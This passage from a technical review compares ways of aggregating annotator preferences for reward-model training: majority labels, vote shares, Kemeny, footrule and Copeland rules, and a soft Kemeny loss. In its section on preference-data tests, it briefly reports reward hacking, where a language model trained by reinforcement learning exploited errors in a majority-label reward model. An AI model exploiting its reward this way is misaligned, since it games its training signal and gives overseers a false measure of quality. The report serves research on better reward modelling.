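| Vote shares as soft labels | ABC | 0.27, 0, −0.27 |
| Every annotator's comparisons | ABC | 0.27, 0, −0.27 |
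| Listwise loss on every ranking | ACB | 0.14, −0.08, −0.05 |
| Number of outputs ranked below, from Kemeny | ABC | 2, 1, 0 |

The listwise loss ranks C just above B, even though three of the five annotators prefer B to C. This is because four annotators rank C second, and the loss counts each of those placements in C's favour. A developer who switches to a listwise loss to avoid an explicit consensus ranking is still choosing an aggregation rule, and on this profile that rule gives the same order as footrule.

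### Majority labels against separate labels

Majority labels exaggerate reward gaps, and adding annotators makes this worse. If 60% of a population prefers one output to another, the correct Bradley-Terry reward gap is 0.41. Across many such pairs, a model fit to majority labels gives a gap of 0.61 with three annotators per pair, 0.77 with five and 1.7 with 25. Adding annotators makes the labels more accurate but moves the predicted probabilities further from the true vote shares.

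*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the consequences for a linear classifier. Each of m labelers labels every example, using the same underlying rule with independent random errors. A linear Bradley-Terry reward model fits this setup if each example is the difference between two outputs' features. The table shows how the results change with m, ignoring constants, when the features follow a normal distribution.

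| | All labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the learned rule, correct noise model | 1/m | 1/√m |
| Exaggeration of gaps, correct noise model | None | √m |
| Variance of the learned rule, wrong noise model | Does not fall | 1/√m |
| Exaggeration of gaps, wrong noise model | Does not grow | √m |

With 25 labelers and the correct noise model, using every label cuts the variance by a factor of about 25, compared with about 5 for majority labels. A developer using majority labels would need roughly five times as many examples to learn the rule equally well. The advantage of using every label shrinks when the labels are very noisy.

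The third row is the best theoretical argument for aggregating first. The noise model could be wrong, for example because some labelers are more careful than others. Adding labelers then makes the vote share on each example more precise, but it doesn't shrink the mismatch between those shares and the model's probability curve. Majority labels depend less on the shape of the curve, because with enough labelers they show only which side of the boundary an example is on.

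In experiments on two real datasets and a large partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that majority labels gave poorly calibrated predictions and more classification errors than the raw labels did. The theory assumes that annotators share one rule, so these results don't cover annotators who want different things. They do cover Kemeny labels whenever the majorities contain no cycle, because Kemeny and majority labels are then identical. Footrule labels can also contradict a majority, as they do on B and C in the example, and the theory doesn't cover how much that harms the predictions.

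*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on more general grounds. A classifier outputs a probability distribution, so its training target should be one too, and when people systematically disagree, their vote shares estimate that distribution far better than any single vote. But the benefits can be small. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which used Arabic comments labelled for sexism, training on soft labels or individual annotators' labels changed the models' overall agreement with annotators less than it changed which comments they agreed on. The models were also weak at predicting where annotators disagreed, beating a simple word-count baseline by 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

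### Tests on preference data

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on preference data in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same pairs with either vote shares or majority labels, then tested them on RewardBench, where each pair has an agreed better answer, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. These results are for a 3-billion-parameter model.

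| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | **59.3%** | **0.236** |
| MultiPref, majority | **75.9%** | **0.194** | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | **79.4%** | **0.169** | **60.9%** | **0.267** |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Vote shares did better in three of the four comparisons. The exception was MultiPref on RewardBench, where majority labels were 4.2 points more accurate. RewardBench may suit majority labels because its pairs have clear answers, but that doesn't explain why vote shares did better for HelpSteer3 on the same benchmark.

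The researchers then used the MultiPref reward models to improve a small language model, with a larger reward model judging quality. When they sampled several outputs and kept the one with the highest reward, the two kinds of label did about equally well. With reinforcement learning, the language model trained against the majority-label reward model quickly got worse, because it learned to exploit errors in the reward. This is what we would expect if majority labels mostly get the order right but distort the differences in reward. However, this evidence comes from one dataset and one small language model, and the judge, also a reward model, may share the others' mistakes.

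Vote shares also lose information, because a 50–50 split could mean that annotators see little difference between two outputs or that half strongly prefer each one. A Bradley-Terry model assigns a reward gap of zero in both cases. Fang and colleagues instead predict an average reward and a variance for each output. Pairwise votes alone can't determine both, since doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so they fix the scale with labels that rate each output as poor, medium or good. With those labels, accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the labels came from other reward models and language models, so some of the gain may come from those models' earlier training.

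With only a few annotators, vote shares are noisy. Three annotators will all agree 28% of the time on a pair that splits the population 60 to 40, and no finite reward gap fits a unanimous vote. One remedy is to average the votes with a prior guess, for example by adding one imaginary vote to each side. A 3–0 vote then becomes 4–1, or 80%, which gives a reward gap of 1.39.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, tested whether more elaborate methods improve on this kind of average. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then used the answers of a few people in one half of the group to predict how the other half answered. With yes-or-no answers, a trained predictor was barely better than the average. With five-point answers it needed about 44% fewer people than the average did, and with eleven-point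 answers about 54% fewer. If the same holds for preferences between outputs, asking how much better one output is would help a developer with few annotators more than improving how the votes are combined.

### A loss that approximates Kemeny

A developer can also aim for the Kemeny order without computing a consensus first. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the Bradley-Terry loss on each comparison with

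$$\sigma\left(-\frac{y\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

Here y is 1 if the annotator preferred the first output and −1 otherwise, and τ is a temperature that the developer chooses. If the rewards differ by 1 and τ = 1, the loss is 0.27 when the reward model agrees with the annotator and 0.73 when it disagrees. At τ = 0.1, these losses are almost exactly 0 and 1. As τ approaches zero, the total loss approaches the number of pairwise disagreements. An and colleagues prove that the order with the lowest loss then approaches a Kemeny ranking, or the closest order to one that the reward model can represent.

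Dividing the rewards by the temperature τ and adding Gumbel noise produces a random ranking in which one output beats another with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The soft Kemeny loss is the average disagreement cost of that random ranking, so it can't fall below the Kemeny cost, the lowest cost any ranking can have. If each output can have any reward, the loss approaches the Kemeny cost at every temperature when the rewards follow a Kemeny ranking and their gaps grow without limit. Soft Kemeny therefore uses vote sizes to decide which majorities to overrule, but the reward gaps it produces don't reflect those sizes.

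The loss also has a difficult shape for training. Its slope has size

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)\left(1-\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

which is largest when the rewards are equal and vanishes when they are far apart. An and colleagues present this as a strength for pairs already in the right order, since there is no reason to keep widening the gap. But the slope vanishes just as quickly for pairs in the wrong order. If the reward model has a pair the wrong way round by 5 at τ = 1, the slope is 0.007, compared with 0.993 for Bradley-Terry, so the mistake could last a long time. Starting with a high temperature and lowering it gradually might help. On the other hand, no comparison can add more than 1 to the loss, which limits the damage from a careless label.

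The experiments use synthetic preferences among 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, each with its own reward. Soft Kemeny came substantially closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. When the preferences came from a mix of groups with different tastes, soft Kemeny always ranked the Condorcet winner first, while Bradley-Terry often didn't.

In these results, Bradley-Terry was far from the Kemeny ranking in every setting, which is puzzling for the settings where each alternative had a fixed utility. If all pairs are equally common and a larger difference in utility always means a larger majority, Borda, Kemeny and an idealised Bradley-Terry fit all give the utility order. Some of the gap may therefore come from sampling or optimisation rather than the loss. An and colleagues didn't train a language model or use human comparisons, and they note that their theory doesn't cover limited samples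 or the reinforcement learning that follows.

### When outputs share features

Real reward models compute rewards from features that many outputs share, so a label on one pair of outputs affects the rewards of others. Micha and colleagues study a simple version of this problem, which they call linear social choice, where each output's reward is a weighted sum of its feature values. Some rankings are then impossible, whatever the weights.

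Bradley-Terry training violates two basic conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs form a ranking that the reward model can represent, training returns that ranking. Training with other convex losses, such as exponential or hinge loss, also violates both conditions.

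The paper's counterexample shows why. Let A have features (2, 1), B (1, 1) and C (0, 0), and suppose 60% of annotators rank them ABC and 40% rank them CBA. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.27 and the second a weight of 0. Now add a near-copy of each output, with C's copy having slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Every annotator can prefer this copy to C, the majority because they value the second feature highly and the minority because they dislike the first. But if the copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted weights barely change, so C's copy gets a lower reward than C.

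Training on majority labels satisfies majority consistency, but Micha and colleagues prove that no method using only these labels can guarantee Pareto optimality. The labels don't show which preferences are unanimous, so when no weights can satisfy every label, training may violate a unanimous preference.

Kemeny counts votes, but restricting it to orders that a linear reward can produce (linear Kemeny) causes the same failure. Micha and colleagues give an example with 20 outputs and six annotators. The outputs form seven groups, each with a natural order, and no weights can produce all seven orders at once. One group is a pair on which all six annotators agree. Reversing this pair adds 6 disagreements, while reversing any of the other groups, which have three outputs each, adds 12. Linear Kemeny therefore reverses the unanimous pair, for a total of 24 disagreements instead of 30. This example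 contradicts *Differential Voting*, which lists linear Kemeny as Pareto optimal. Ordinary Kemeny, which can return any order, is Pareto optimal.

A modified Copeland rule satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the outputs that some weights can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. Micha and colleagues present their results as a way to compare methods, and did not try to outperform existing ones. Training a real reward model also changes its features, so we can't infer from these examples how often the failures happen. But the examples do show that even a perfect consensus for each prompt doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow it.

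### Rewards built from ranks

*RRC*, the method by Wang and colleagues from the first section, turns a Kemeny-style ranking into rewards. In the main experiments, its generative reward model compared each of the 28 pairs of eight outputs up to eight times, and each output received a reward of 0.1 for every output ranked below it.

These rewards are evenly spaced, whether the votes between neighbours were 8 to 0 or 5 to 3. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If we ignore a separate reward for correct formatting, the best of eight outputs always scores 1.53 and the worst −1.53, even if all eight are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues say reward gaps should be proportional to gaps in quality, but ranks achieve this only roughly.

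The paper's main result is a rise in the AlpacaEval2 win rate from 35.8% to 41.3%, but most of that gain does not come from Kemeny aggregation.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|
| Predicted probability that the output is better | 35.8% |
| Rank among the eight outputs | 38.7% |
| Rank among the eight outputs, with eight votes per pair and cycle repair | 40.0% |
| Wins against eight fixed reference outputs | 39.4% |
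| Wins against eight fixed reference outputs, with eight votes per pair | 41.3% |

The 41.3% result came from comparing each output only with fixed reference outputs, which leaves no cycles to repair. In an ablation study, removing only the repair lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, the drops were 1.3 and 1.5 points. Scores were higher with the repair in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

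According to the paper's pseudocode, the version without repair sorts outputs by how many majority contests they win. The ablation therefore compares approximate Kemeny with Copeland rather than with the raw votes. A separate test used the same number of queries for each method with the smaller reward model. Averaging the predicted probabilities gave 30.1%, compared with 36.4% for ranks without repair. This suggests turning the judgments into ranks helps, whichever voting rule produces the ranks. The researchers could also have computed exact Kemeny rankings for only eight outputs, but they didn't, so the results don't show how much the approximation affects performance.

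All the votes come from one model, so the results are hard to apply to people. An 8 to 0 vote means that the reward model gave the same answer eight times, possibly because of a consistent bias, whereas eight annotators would at least have different biases.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) takes a similar approach. Before each update of the language model, it keeps as many of a model judge's preferences as it can without leaving a cycle. This is essentially the Kemeny problem. It treats cycles as random errors, so it may discard real information when the judge creates a cycle by using different criteria for different pairs.

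### Choosing which pairs to compare

Choosing comparisons better can also improve the training signal. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with known values and noisy comparisons between them. Their Borda-Copeland method compares every pair once and counts wins. Its scores correlated with the true values at about 0.96, much better than scores from a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs. But it used 4,950 comparisons, while the Bradley-Terry fit used about 550.

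In "Borda-Copeland", "Copeland" refers to comparing every pair, not to the Copeland voting rule. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, an idealised Bradley-Terry fit also gives the Borda order, so any advantage in ordering must come from which pairs were compared. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also say that the other methods performed similarly with the same budget. But in their second experiment, Bradley-Terry needed about 20,000 random pairs to match Borda-Copeland.

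The study's other main method may be more useful in practice. It runs a tournament that pairs items whose results are hardest to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed about 17,500 to match it. However, annotators have to work in rounds, because each round's pairs depend on earlier results. The study didn't train a reward model, and it recommends these methods for collecting data, not as replacements for the Bradley-Terry model.

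### The missing footrule experiment

No published reward model seems to have been trained on a footrule consensus. The closest papers are *RewardAnything*, which merges rankings by a different rule, and *LLMs Judge Themselves*, which doesn't train a reward model.

An experiment to fill this gap would need several people to rank the same outputs completely, on thousands of prompts. *CoVal* has the right kind of rankings, but its follow-up study covers only 140 prompts. Every reward model should start from the same weights and see the same prompts for the same number of training steps, with only the labels changing:

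- every annotator's comparisons, kept together by prompt
- vote shares
- pairwise majority labels
- Kemeny labels
- footrule labels, with and without local Kemenization
- the ranking of one randomly chosen annotator

The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for separate comparisons and vote shares, so any difference between models trained on the two would show how much results vary by chance. A comparison with a random annotator's ranking would show whether footrule aggregation is worth doing.

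How much footrule and Kemeny aggregation differ depends heavily on the length of the rankings. With three annotators and three outputs, at least one ranking is always optimal under both rules, so they can differ only in how they break ties. If ties are broken at random and annotators follow the Mallows model, the labels differ on about 1.5% of pairs when two annotators agree 73% of the time, and on about 4% when they agree 63% of the time. Two reward models trained on such similar labels would be almost impossible to tell apart. Reliably detecting even a one-point difference in accuracy, at around 70%, takes about 33,000 independent test comparisons per model, though testing both models on the same pairs reduces this number.

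The researchers should therefore have at least five people rank perhaps six to nine outputs, and count how many labels differ before they train anything. They could then sample more heavily from prompts where Kemeny and footrule disagree, and report those prompts separately.

To evaluate the reward models, researchers should have a new group of annotators judge held-out pairs, then measure accuracy and how well the predicted probabilities match vote shares. Some prompts should have answers with a known order of quality, because a model can predict annotators well and still share their mistakes. The last step would be to use each reward model both to pick the best of several outputs and for reinforcement learning, with people judging the results. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, reward models trained on majority labels did about as well as those trained on vote shares at picking the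 best of several outputs but quickly fell behind in reinforcement learning, so a test without reinforcement learning could miss some of the harm from using a consensus.
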